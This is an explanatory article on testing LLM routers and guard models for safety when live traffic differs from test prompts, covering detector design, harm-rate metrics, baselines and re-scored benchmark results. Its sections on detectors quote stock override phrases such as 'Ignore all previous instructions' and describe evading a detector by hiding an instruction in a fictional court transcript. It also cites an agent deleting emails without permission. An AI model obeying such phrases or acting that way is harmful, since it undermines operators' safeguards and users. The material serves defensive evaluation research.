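# Safety evaluations of LLM routers when deployment traffic differs from the test prompts

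## What LLM routers do and how their safety is tested

Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and other services on large language models (LLMs) often run several models, because models differ in price, speed, skill and how readily they comply with dangerous requests. An LLM router reads each request and chooses which model answers it, or which safety filter checks it. The models it can choose from form the model pool, and k is the number of models in the pool. Early routers were mostly used to save money, by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, but operators now use them for safety as well.

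### Three jobs

The most familiar job of an LLM router is to choose which model answers a request. The router estimates how well each model in the pool would handle the request and at what price, then forwards it to one of them. This choice affects safety even when the operator cares only about cost, because the cheaper model may comply with a request that the more expensive one would refuse.

A router can also choose between guard models, which are classifiers that label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Guard models, like answering models, vary in size and speciality. A guard router selects only the guard model, not the answering model. In *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, the router uses a large guard only when it predicts that a small one will err. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the router sends each conversation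 to specialist guards, or to none if the conversation looks harmless.

A router or filter can also divert a risky-looking request to a fallback model instead of the model that would normally handle it. Some systems return a fixed refusal without calling any model.

### One request through vLLM Semantic Router

The vLLM Semantic Router does all of this in one place. It is open-source software from the community around vLLM, a program for running LLMs on one's own servers. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Suppose a bank runs the router in front of two models, as in AIBrix's *vLLM Semantic Router*, a guide to using it on a model-serving platform. Qwen3-8B answers science and reasoning questions, and Llama 3 8B answers business, legal and general ones. After some small talk, a customer asks the bank's assistant to forget its instructions and explain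 how to move cash without the bank reporting it.

The router first extracts what its designers call signals. Simple rules match keywords and detect the language in under a millisecond. Small neural classifiers, which take roughly 10 to 120 milliseconds, estimate the subject of the request and look for personal data and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The rules and classifiers all run in parallel. Liu and colleagues count thirteen types of signal, and the notes for version 0.3, which vLLM (2026) released in June, list eighteen.

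The operator can use two kinds of jailbreak detector. One is a trained classifier, which returns a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 and fires when the confidence reaches a threshold. The other compares a message m with two stored lists, one of known attacks ("Ignore all previous instructions") and one of ordinary requests ("What is the weather today"). Its score is

δ(m) = (similarity of m to the nearest attack) − (similarity of m to the nearest ordinary request),

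and it fires by default at 0.10. If the operator includes the conversation history, the detector scores every message the user has sent and keeps the highest value, so that later small talk does not hide an earlier attack.

The operator also sets which detector counts for which traffic. In one configuration from Liu and colleagues, requests about economics face a confidence threshold of 0.4 and all other requests face a threshold of 0.65. If the detector's confidence for the bank customer's message is 0.5, the router refuses it as an economics question but would let the same text through if it were classified under another subject. An error in the subject classifier, which Liu and colleagues trained on the exam categories of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, can therefore loosen the safety check. This is guard routing only in a loose sense, because every detector runs and the router then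 selects the verdict that applies. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of guard routing from the same project, in which a safe-or-unsafe classifier checks every request and only the requests it flags go on to a second classifier with nine hazard classes. The operator can then block the request, log it or, where misinformation is the worry, send it to a fallback model with stronger factual grounding.

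The bank's customer instead gets a fixed refusal, which the router returns before searching its cache of earlier answers, fetching documents or selecting a model. The refusal has the same format as an ordinary completed answer, so a tester who reads only the text cannot tell whether the router or a model refused. But the response headers record which detector fired.

If no detector had fired, the router would have chosen between Qwen and Llama. Liu and colleagues offer thirteen methods for making this choice, which they say all aim to maximize estimated quality − λ × cost, where λ is the weight the operator gives to cost. Rules applied earlier handle safety by stopping a request or shortening the list of candidate models, and the formula has no separate term for harm. In agent sessions, where the model calls external tools, vLLM also lets operators lock the choice of model while a tool call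 is open, so one decision covers several later steps.

As evidence that the system works, Liu and colleagues report latencies, memory use and functional tests, such as checks that the router blocks a jailbreak and detects personal data. They do not report how often the complete system fails to prevent harm. vLLM's July post *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) proposes stricter tests for the project's next stage: scoring the whole system as if it were one model, comparing it with the best fixed model using the same amount of compute, and stress-testing it with workloads that change over time.

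### The usual evaluation, with a small example

Researchers who measure harm commonly have every model answer every prompt, then have a judge label each answer as harmful or not. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) applies this method to HELM Safety, a public set of safety prompts with the answers of many models. It uses 44 models, 393 prompts in seven categories, and two automated judges, and counts an answer as harmful if either judge does. The result is a grid with a zero or one for each of the 17,292 answers.

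The evaluator then sets part of the prompts aside as test data and fits the router on the rest. The fitted router uses only the text of a request to predict how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, and it picks the model with the lowest prediction. The evaluator scores that choice by looking up the existing label for the model's answer. This is usually repeated in five rounds, so that each prompt is used once as test data. Because scoring requires no further model calls, trying many pools takes little compute, and Bhatti and Vaddina average their results across 200 different pools at each of the sizes k = 2, 3 and 5.

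The main result is the harm rate, the share of requests on which the system produces output judged harmful. For comparison, the evaluator also calculates the harm rate for a random choice of model, for the best fixed model (one model answers every request), and for the oracle router, a hypothetical router that picks the least harmful model for each request. The following made-up test has five prompts and two models, A and B.

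| Prompt | A's answer harmful? | B's answer harmful? | Predicted risk for A | Predicted risk for B | Router picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a phishing email | yes | no | 0.8 | 0.3 | B |
| 2. Break into a neighbour's shed | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | B |
| 3. Insult a religious group | yes | yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| 4. Maximum dose of a painkiller | no | no | 0.5 | 0.1 | B |
| 5. Malware request inside a role-play | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | A |

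Model A gives harmful answers to two of the five prompts, a harm rate of 0.4, and model B has a harm rate of 0.6. Choosing between them at random gives an average harm rate of 0.5. The oracle router fails only on prompt 3, where both models give harmful answers, so its harm rate is 0.2. Headroom is the harm rate of the best fixed model, here A, minus that of the oracle router. It is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the most by which any router over these two models could improve on A.

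AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures the router's predictions but not its choices between models. Model A gave two harmful and three harmless answers, which makes six pairs. The predictions rank five of them correctly (prompt 3 should have scored above prompt 4), so the AUROC is 0.83. The predictions for B also have an AUROC of 0.83. But the router's harm rate is 0.4, the same as using A for every prompt. AUROC compares one model's scores across prompts, while the router has to compare two models on a single prompt, and it gets that comparison wrong on prompt 2.

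For guard models, which output yes or no, researchers more often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the unsafe class. If the predictions for A were used as a guard that flags every answer scoring 0.4 or more, it would flag prompts 1, 3 and 4. Two of the three flags are right, so precision is 0.67. The guard flags both harmful answers, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67 = 0.8. With the cutoff at 0.6, the guard flags only prompt 1 and F1 falls to 0.67, but AUROC does not change.

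A harm rate alone does not penalise a model that refuses everything, so careful evaluators also count refusals of harmless prompts. HELM Safety includes XSTest, a test set that uses 250 of its 450 prompts for this purpose.

The "best fixed model" can be chosen using either the training data or the test data. The training-chosen baseline is the single model that did best on the training data. The hindsight baseline is the single model that did best on the test data, which the evaluator can identify only after seeing the test labels. A did better on these five test prompts, so it is the hindsight baseline. If B had done less harm on the training prompts, a deployer would have installed B, and it would be the training-chosen baseline. The selection cost is the test harm rate of the training-chosen baseline minus that of the hindsight baseline, which in this example is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It can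 never be negative, because no fixed model beats the hindsight baseline on the test data.

In the example, the router ties with A and beats B by 0.2, so the verdict on it depends entirely on which of the two the evaluator compares it with. Headroom is also 0.2 over A but 0.4 over B, so a headroom figure means little unless the evaluator reports how they chose the fixed model. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that even LLMRouterBench, a major routing benchmark, chooses it in hindsight.

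### How traffic can differ from the test

Distribution shift is any difference between the requests a system is tested on and those it receives in deployment. It comes in several forms, and a system that handles one can fail under another.

Deployment can bring new kinds of request. Suppose a detector compares each message with stored examples of attacks and ordinary requests. If someone hides an instruction in a long fictional court transcript, and the text is no closer to the stored attacks than to the ordinary requests, the detector does not flag it. A test set made of rewordings of the stored attacks would not reveal this failure.

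Known kinds of request can also arrive in different proportions than in the test. Suppose half of live requests resemble prompt 1 in the table and the other half are split equally among prompts 2 to 5. A's harm rate rises to 0.625 and B's falls to 0.375, so B is now the better fixed model, even though neither model's answers have changed. The share of requests that are harmful, called prevalence, can also differ. Suppose a guard catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If half of requests are harmful, about 95 percent of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.92. If one request in a hundred is harmful, about 15 percent of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.26. AUROC doesn't change with prevalence as long as the mix of requests within the harmful and harmless groups stays the same.

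Finally, the meaning of "harmful" can change while the requests stay the same. In an example from Mo and colleagues, an AI agent deletes emails without permission. This breaks agent safety rules but may not fit any category in a policy for offensive content. Changing the judge can also change what is labeled harmful, even under the same policy. Mo and colleagues had three commercial LLMs label 32,460 samples using the same fifteen unsafe categories. All three agreed on both whether a sample was unsafe and which categories applied for 20,133 samples (62 percent), and human annotators settled the rest. Two evaluators can therefore test the same system on the same prompts and report different harm rates without either making a mistake.

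### Random and held-out-group splits

How the evaluator divides prompts between training and testing determines which of these shifts a test can reveal. In a random split, training and test prompts come from the same categories. On HELM Safety, for example, the router would be trained and tested on different prompts from the same seven categories. In a held-out-group split, whole categories, datasets or task suites appear only in the test set, so the router is tested on subjects absent from its training data. Bhatti and Vaddina group their data by attack family, subject category, code repository or user task, depending on the dataset. They avoid random splits over templates because, when a dataset contains many variants of one attack template, a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, and a router that has only memorised the template appears to have learned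 to recognise harm.

A random split therefore overstates how well the router will perform if deployment brings new kinds of request, and a hindsight baseline overstates how well a single fixed model would perform instead. The two errors are independent and bias the comparison in opposite directions, so an evaluation that contains both can look fair because they happen to offset each other.

A held-out-group split does not replicate deployment either. Live traffic mixes familiar and unfamiliar requests in proportions that are unknown at test time, and the groups are whichever ones the dataset's creators happened to distinguish. The split may well be harder than live traffic for some products and easier for others. The definition of "harmful" also stays the same across the split, because the same judges label both parts.

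Suppose a routed system produces harmful output on 3 percent of test prompts. Its operator wants to know how it will behave next month, when the users and attacks will be different and the content policy may be too. This depends on whether a safety score measured on test prompts still holds when deployment requests are of different kinds or come in different proportions. If the score changes, the operator also wants to know whether the router is still a better choice than the single model they could have picked in advance, and whether they would notice the change in time to act.

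## What theory says a test score can guarantee

The operator's 3 percent is an average over the test prompts, so each kind of request counts in proportion to its share of the test set. Live traffic has different proportions. A few mathematical results bound how far such a score can be from the true value, but most assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, which the operator doubts.

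### The mix of requests

Suppose a router produces harmful output on 2 percent of requests in category A and on 30 percent in category B. If 90 percent of the test prompts belong to A, its harm rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

If live traffic splits evenly between the two categories, the harm rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

The router makes the same choices as before and the models give the same answers. Only the weights have changed.

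If an evaluator publishes the harm rate for each category, operators can calculate the overall rate for their own mix of A and B, which must be between 2 and 30 percent. They can't work out either the rate or the range from the overall test score alone, because a router with 4.8 percent harm in both categories would get the same score, and its harm rate wouldn't change with the mix.

The mix can also change which system is safer. Suppose the alternative is a single model with 6 percent harm in both categories. The router is safer on the test set, but the single model is safer when B makes up more than one seventh of the traffic.

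Reweighting works only if the harm rate within each category stays the same. Categories are coarse, and attackers look for the requests within a category that get through, so the live rate for B may be well above 30 percent. A category without test prompts has no measured rate. If a tenth of live requests are of a new kind and the rest keep the 90/10 mix, the overall harm rate could be from 4.3 percent (if the new requests never lead to harm) to 14.3 percent (if they always do). The test data cannot narrow that range. Importance weighting, a more general way of reweighting a test score, also cannot estimate the harm rate for kinds of requests missing from the test set.

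### How rare harmful requests are

Prevalence is a special case of the mix, with harmful and harmless requests as the two categories. It matters most for filters and guard models, because their precision (the share of flags that are correct) depends on it directly. If π is the prevalence,

precision = π × (catch rate) / [π × (catch rate) + (1 − π) × (false-flag rate)].

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that monitor for malicious behavior, uses this formula to report precision at a stated base rate instead of the precision observed on its test set.

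If half of the prompts are harmful, a filter that catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones has a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01), or 97.8 percent. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a million requests contain 1,000 harmful ones, of which the filter catches 900, and 999,000 harmless ones, of which it flags 19,980. Its precision is then 900 / 20,880, or 4.3 percent.

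The same calculation is easier in odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a request is harmful, multiplied by the ratio of the catch rate to the false-flag rate. For this filter that ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, whatever the traffic. To keep 97.8 percent precision at one harmful request in a thousand, the filter would need a false-flag rate of about 1 in 50,000. A test set with 250 harmless prompts, such as XSTest, cannot establish a rate that low, because it would probably show no false flags even if the true rate were 1 in 500.

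*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through similar numbers for defences against deception. A defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and lets 99 percent of harmless interactions pass has a precision of 47.6 percent when 1 percent of interactions are attacks. When attacks are ten times rarer, it has to let 99.9 percent of harmless interactions pass to keep about the same precision. Since operators rarely know the base rate, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, with a false-flag rate that reflects the deployment's own harmless traffic. A filter could, for example, wrongly flag 2 percent of the harmless prompts in a test set but 6 percent of a hospital's ordinary questions.

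AUROC shows none of this because, unlike precision, it doesn't change with prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing this difference in 2015. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble and finds that the base rate reverses which system is better in practice. When 1 percent of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 57 percent and the ensemble only 13 percent, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

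When a router sends flagged requests to a fallback model, low prevalence changes which requests the fallback mostly handles. If half the test set is harmful, the filter above sends the fallback 46 percent of requests, nearly all of them harmful. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the filter sends it about 2 percent of requests, and about 96 percent of those are harmless. Users will then mostly notice how well the fallback answers ordinary questions, which the half-harmful test set hardly measures. The harmful requests that get past the filter fall from 5 percent of all traffic to 0.01 percent, but only because harmful requests are rarer, since the filter still misses one in ten of them.

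### SafeRoute's risk bound

Lee and colleagues offer a theorem about SafeRoute, their router between a small and a large guard model. Its oracle calls the large guard only when the large guard is right and the small one is wrong. The theorem is

R(adaptive) ≤ R(oracle) + M × √P(misrouting).

R is the average loss of the guard that each system uses. P(misrouting) is the probability that the router and the oracle pick different guards. M measures how much the choice of guard matters, and is the root mean square difference between the two guards' losses across requests.

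The router's and the oracle's losses can differ only on requests where they pick different guards, and there the difference is at most the gap between the two guards' losses. The average difference is therefore at most the average of the loss gap multiplied by an indicator that is 1 when the picks differ and 0 otherwise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the product of the root mean squares of the loss gap and the indicator, which are M and √P(misrouting).

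The square root makes the bound loose when the misrouting probability is small. On the test part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of labeled prompts and responses, the oracle calls the large guard for 5.09 percent of examples. A router that always uses the small guard therefore has a misrouting probability of only 0.0509, but under the bound its risk can exceed the oracle's by up to 0.23 × M. For a trained router that misroutes 1 percent of examples, the limit is still 0.1 × M. The formula also counts some harmless misrouting as error. If both guards are right and the router calls the large one, the only effect is extra computing time.

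The theorem takes all its averages over a single data distribution. It also holds for live traffic, but then R(oracle), M and P(misrouting) must be the values for live traffic, which nobody has measured. Suppose M is 0.5 and the misrouting probability is 0.04 on the test data, so that the bound adds 0.10 to the oracle's risk. If a tenth of requests in deployment are of a new kind and the router misroutes all of these, the misrouting probability rises to 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.136. M also doubles to about 1 if the guards' losses on the new requests differ by 2.8, as they do when one guard is almost certain of the right label and the other gives it a probability of 6 percent. The bound then adds 0.37 instead of the 0.10 calculated from the test data, and the oracle's own risk may also have gone up.

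Lee and colleagues note that more training examples should reduce misrouting and so tighten the bound, which is true if the examples come from the same distribution. They list their method's dependence on how representative the training data are as a limitation. The loss in the theorem is cross-entropy, which penalizes a guard more when it gives the correct label less probability. So even without any distribution shift, the theorem limits a guard's prediction loss but does not establish how often users receive harmful output.

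### What hindsight adds to a baseline

An operator deciding whether to install a router wants to compare it with a single model, but if that model is chosen for its high test score, the score tends to overstate its performance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it falls short of its estimate on average. This happens even if none of the estimates is biased, because a high estimate is partly good luck. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, and all of it is error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that the shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, since luck then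 has less influence on which option is chosen.

The hindsight baseline is an example of this, except that it selects the lowest harm rate instead of the highest value. Bhatti and Vaddina use the idea to analyze the selection cost, which is the gap in test harm rate between the training-chosen and hindsight baselines. This cost can never be negative, so a positive value is unsurprising and only its size is informative. Suppose the pool has k models and the evaluator uses m requests for training and n for testing.

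To see where the cost comes from, imagine that the evaluator also knew each model's true harm rate, meaning its expected rate on the distribution that supplies the test requests. Insert the lowest true rate between the two test scores, and the average cost splits into two parts:

- regret = (true rate of the training-chosen baseline, on average) − (lowest true rate)
- optimism = (lowest true rate) − (test score of the hindsight baseline, on average)

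The split works because the training-chosen baseline depends only on training requests, so its test score equals its true rate on average. Regret is the real harm from installing the wrong model. Optimism is the luck in the hindsight baseline's test score, which nobody could get in deployment.

Optimism is at most √(log k / 2n), with the natural logarithm. A model's test score is an average of n zeros and ones, so it rarely strays far from the true rate, and a standard inequality limits how far the luckiest of k such averages strays on average. The models' errors may be correlated with each other. Each of the five test rounds on HELM Safety has about 79 prompts. With n = 79 the bound is

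√(0.693 / 158) = 0.066 for k = 2, and √(3.784 / 158) = 0.155 for k = 44.

Going from 2 models to 44 raises the bound by a factor of only 2.3. Halving it takes four times as many test prompts.

Regret is at most √(log k / 2m) + 2Δ, where Δ is the shift, the largest difference, over all models in the pool, between a model's expected harm rate on the training distribution and on the test distribution. The first term accounts for chance error in the training scores and disappears as m grows. The second term has a factor of 2 because a shift can make the chosen model look safer in training than it is and also make the best model look more dangerous. Suppose model A has a harm rate of 10 percent on the training distribution and 20 percent in deployment, while model B goes from 14 percent to 5 percent. A deployer with unlimited training data picks A and has a regret of 15 points. Δ is 10 points,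 so the bound allows a regret of up to 20. More data from the training distribution would only make the deployer more confident in A.

These bounds show where selection can cause a loss, but they don't predict how large it will be. Suppose every model's harm rate rises by 10 points in deployment. Δ is again 10 points and the bound on regret is again 20, but the ranking of the models hasn't changed, so a deployer with plenty of training data has zero regret. Optimism can also be well below its limit. Two models that both have a true harm rate of 20 percent, with independent errors, give an optimism of about 0.025 on 79 prompts, compared with a limit of 0.066. If their true rates are 5 and 40 percent, the optimism is close to zero, because the safer model is selected nearly every time. Adding models to the pool raises the limit, but it may not raise the optimism at all if the added models are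 plainly worse.

Bhatti and Vaddina use the result only to explain the sign and possible sources of the selection cost. All the selection costs they measured on HELM Safety lie below the optimism bound, so the bound alone can't separate luck from shift. They compare random splits with held-out categories to do that. The bounds also assume that requests are independent draws. Prompts from one held-out category often resemble each other, so 79 of them may carry less information than 79 independent requests, and the actual limit may be higher than 0.155.

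### How much of the oracle's advantage a router can get

Headroom, the gap between the best fixed model and the oracle router, is often the main argument for routing. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes it from two other quantities that are easily confused with it. The paper studies accuracy, so its oracle is right whenever at least one model in the pool answers correctly.

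The oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the truly best fixed model. It equals the probability that this model is wrong while some other model is right. A router can't observe which model is right, so it has to choose based on a signal such as the prompt or a subject label. The second quantity is the gain of the best possible router that uses only that signal. The last is the gain of a trained router on new examples, and it can be negative.

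The gain available from the signal lies between zero and the oracle gap, and it can be zero even when the gap is large. For example, if two models each answer correctly half the time, at random and independently of the prompt and each other, at least one is right on 75 percent of questions, so the oracle gap is 25 points. But a router gains nothing from reading the prompt, because neither model is better on any particular prompt. If a trained router fails to beat the best fixed model, the prompt may still contain information that a better router could use.

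The optimizer's curse also affects measurements of the oracle gap. If evaluators pick the best fixed model on the test data, its score is too high on average and the measured gap too small. Shihab and colleagues show that the usual confidence interval also loses its guarantee, because it assumes the evaluator chose the baseline in advance. They instead compute an interval for the oracle's accuracy and one for every model in the pool, each wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95 percent probability. The lower limit for the gap is then the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit of any model, which is valid whichever model is truly best. The corrected interval for the gap is wider than the usual one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it runs from 1.6 to 18.1 points, compared with 6.6 to 13.6 for the usual interval.

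They applied this to eight small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of science, commonsense, arithmetic and general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best fixed model | Oracle | Oracle gap (points) | Corrected 95% interval | Share of gap recovered by strongest prompt router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 14.4% |
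| HellaSwag | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 7.6% |

The researchers observed oracle gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points in their samples. The intervals show only that the true gap is above zero on every benchmark, and is at least 1.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 18.1 on MMLU. The strongest router that reads only the prompt is a fine-tuned text encoder that predicts whether each model will answer correctly. It recovered between 7.5 and 14.4 percent of the gap.

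In absolute terms, that router gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, or three to eight questions on samples of this size. Shihab and colleagues also computed an interval for how much the best of eleven policies (the eight fixed models and three trained routers, including the encoder) gains over the best fixed model. On all four benchmarks, the interval starts at zero and ends between 12 and 21 points. The data therefore neither confirm that any of these routers beats the best fixed model nor rule out a substantial gain. They do show that none of the eleven policies closes the whole oracle gap.

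An evaluator can avoid much of the extra interval width by choosing the baseline on separate data. In a pilot with four models and 100 to 150 questions per benchmark, researchers using the corrected intervals confirmed an oracle gap on only one of three benchmarks. When they chose the baseline on half of the questions and measured the gap on the other half, they confirmed a gap on all three. This gap is relative to the baseline chosen on the first half, which is the model a deployer would have installed.

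The formulas work for any yes-or-no outcome, so an evaluator could count a harmless answer as a correct one and compute the same intervals for safety. The numbers in the table don't carry over to safety, however. For example, a pool that contains one model with no harmful answers has no safety headroom, however much its models differ in accuracy. The intervals also assume that all questions are independent draws from one population, so they cover only further questions from the same benchmarks. Conformal guarantees need only the weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that swapping test and deployment requests wouldn't change their joint distribution, but new kinds of request or a different mix of requests would violate that too. Shihab and colleagues write that, under domain shift, operators have to validate both the model pool and the router again.

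## Re-scoring published safety results with whole categories held out

The bounds show where a change in traffic can do damage, but measuring how much requires data. Bhatti and Vaddina took safety results that other groups had released and scored them twice, once with a random split and once with whole categories held out. The prompts, answers and harm labels were the same both times, so any difference in the scores comes from the split.

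### One dataset, two splits

The main dataset is the HELM Safety grid of 44 models and 393 prompts. A separate logistic regression for each model uses the words and word pairs in a request to estimate how likely that model is to answer harmfully. Both versions of the test have five rounds, and the held-out version keeps all the prompts from any one of the seven categories in the same round.

The estimates' average AUROC falls from 0.856 with a random split to 0.651 with whole categories held out, which cuts their advantage over chance by more than half. They still contain some signal, since estimates trained on shuffled labels score 0.505 and estimates based only on request length score 0.526. The held-out AUROC ranges from no better than chance for some models in the pool to close to 0.8 for others.

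The drop occurs because a random split lets the router learn the category. Suppose a model answers harmfully on 80 percent of requests in category A and 10 percent in category B, and the test contains equal numbers of both. A predictor that recognises only the category then has an AUROC of 0.85. If the evaluator holds out category A and tests on it alone, the predictor gives every request the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

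Better text features recover only a little of the loss. When Bhatti and Vaddina replaced the word counts with embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC on held-out categories rose to 0.690. A small language model they fine-tuned on the task reached 0.667.

If live requests come from the same categories as the training data, the router can use what it learned about those categories, which Bhatti and Vaddina call legitimate information. With a random split, their router's average harm rate is lower than even the hindsight baseline's at every pool size, by 0.015 to 0.036. With categories held out, it is higher than that baseline's by 0.036 to 0.082. Operators can reasonably rely on the random-split result if their users ask about the same subjects month after month, but not if they are installing a router to cope with new kinds of attack.

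### What hindsight is worth under shift

For pools of two models, whether the router appears safer than a single model depends on the baseline. Bhatti and Vaddina drew 200 random pairs from the 44 models and held out whole categories. The average harm rate was about 0.223 for the router, 0.187 for the hindsight baseline, and 0.230 for the training-chosen baseline, which is the model a deployer would have installed. Per thousand requests, the router produced about 36 more harmful answers than the hindsight baseline and 7 fewer than the training-chosen baseline.

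| Pool size k | Hindsight baseline | Training-chosen baseline | Tuned router | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.097 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.113 |

The same reversal occurs at every pool size. The router does not beat the hindsight baseline in any pool, but on average it beats the training-chosen baseline. However, the router and the training-chosen baseline tie in many pools, and the median difference between them is exactly zero at every pool size.

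To find out whether the shift causes the selection cost, Bhatti and Vaddina ran random splits and held-out-category splits on the same requests. The cost rose from 0.003 with random splits to 0.045 with categories held out for pairs, and from 0.030 to 0.113 for the full pool. (The 0.043 in the table comes from a different random draw of pairs.) When they resampled the prompts within each category, the held-out cost stayed above the random-split cost at every pool size.

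For pairs, the average harm added by wrong choices across all cases is the share of cases in which the training data point to the wrong model, multiplied by the average difference in harm in those cases. With random splits, the training data point to the wrong model in 6 percent of cases, and the mistake adds an average of 0.04 to the harm rate. With categories held out, these figures rise to 21 percent and 0.20.

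The last row of the table depends on how the hindsight baseline is chosen. Bhatti and Vaddina choose a new baseline model in each of the five test rounds. With 44 models to pick from, every round has at least one model with no harmful answers, so the baseline's harm rate is zero and no router can beat it. If they instead choose one hindsight model for the whole dataset, as LLMRouterBench does, the selection cost is 0.001 to 0.018 with random splits and 0.022 to 0.084 with categories held out. These numbers are smaller than those in the last row, but the contrast between the two kinds of split remains.

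Bhatti and Vaddina had made the hindsight mistake in their own earlier analysis. They found that the router did more harm than the fixed model on requests where it chose a different model, and concluded that its signal was misleading exactly where it was used. With the full pool, those choices are 10 points worse than the hindsight baseline but 8 points better than the training-chosen one, and the researchers retracted the claim. The 8-point figure is fragile because it rests on only two of the five test rounds. In the other three, the router used the training-chosen model.

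### Why the router settles on one model

The many ties come from the way Bhatti and Vaddina tune the router. It doesn't rank models by the estimate for a request alone, but by a weighted average:

score = λ × (estimated risk for this request) + (1 − λ) × (the model's average estimated risk).

λ is a shrinkage weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the cost weight in vLLM's formula. At λ = 1 the router relies entirely on the request, while at λ = 0 it ignores the request and always picks the model with the lowest average predicted risk. In the earlier five-prompt example, that average is 0.44 for model A and 0.36 for model B. The router picks A for prompts 3 and 5 at λ = 1, only for prompt 5 at λ = 0.2, where A's predicted risk is furthest below B's, and never at λ = 0.

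Bhatti and Vaddina set λ using only the training categories. For pools of 3, 5 and 44 models, the best value was zero in all five test rounds. For pairs, it was zero in four rounds and 0.2 in the other. As a result, the tuned router used more than one model in a test round for only 0.5 percent of the pairs they drew, and never for larger pools. With random splits, it did so for 59 to 100 percent of pools, depending on their size.

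A rule that sends every request to the model with the lowest average predicted risk gets 98 percent of the router's small advantage over the training-chosen baseline for pairs of models, and all of it for larger pools. So the comparison is effectively between two ways of choosing one model, by its predicted risk or by the harm observed in training, and they usually lead to the same model. When λ can differ from pool to pool, some routing returns and harm falls slightly, so the collapse to one model is a result of this tuning method and not of every possible router.

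Accuracy requirements help explain why the tuning ignores the request. Bhatti and Vaddina replaced the real estimates with artificial ones of known quality. At λ = 1, a router over two models needed an AUROC of 0.786 to match the training-chosen baseline and 0.898 to match the hindsight baseline. The measured AUROC was 0.651. These thresholds are rough guides at best, because AUROC alone doesn't determine the outcome. With three models and an AUROC fixed at 0.80, changing only the shape of the score distributions moved the router from 0.010 better than a hindsight baseline to 0.055 worse.

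Routers can also send nearly all requests to one model when there is no shift. In *When Routing Collapses*, Lai and Ye (2026) studied routers that predict the quality of each model's answer and pick the best model within a budget. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, these routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4, the most expensive model, as the budget grew. An oracle that breaks ties in favor of the cheaper model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20 percent of requests. The routers still favored GPT-4 in this way when Lai and Ye trained and tested them on the same data.

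The paper attributes the collapse onto the strongest model to near-ties. On 94.9 percent of RouterBench questions the two best models score the same, so a tiny prediction error decides between them. Adding unbiased random noise to the scores behind the oracle's choices increasingly concentrated those choices on the strongest model. The routers may also be systematically biased toward the strong model, as the paper's newer title, *When LLM Routers Overpay: The Cost of Strong-Model Preference*, suggests. This collapse mainly wastes money. On HELM Safety the router settles on one model for a better reason, because that choice did the least harm on the training categories.

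Problems in the training labels can have a similar effect. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), three versions of a router reached 79.3 percent accuracy on 3,000 questions, the same as always picking the most common choice. Removing features made almost no difference. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes the problem to noisy labels on individual questions and replaces them with averages over clusters of similar questions. This may help on familiar traffic, but it presumably makes the router depend even more on the kinds of request in its training data.

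In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) had 14 models answer 294 questions twice, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. A model got credit for a question only if it was right both times. By that measure, the best single model failed on 29 questions that at least one other model could answer. A fixed table that assigns one model to each type of task closed 21 questions of that gap, and also accounting for language closed another two. If most of a router's possible gain comes from recognising the type of task, it has little to gain when the type is new, which is consistent with the drop on HELM Safety.

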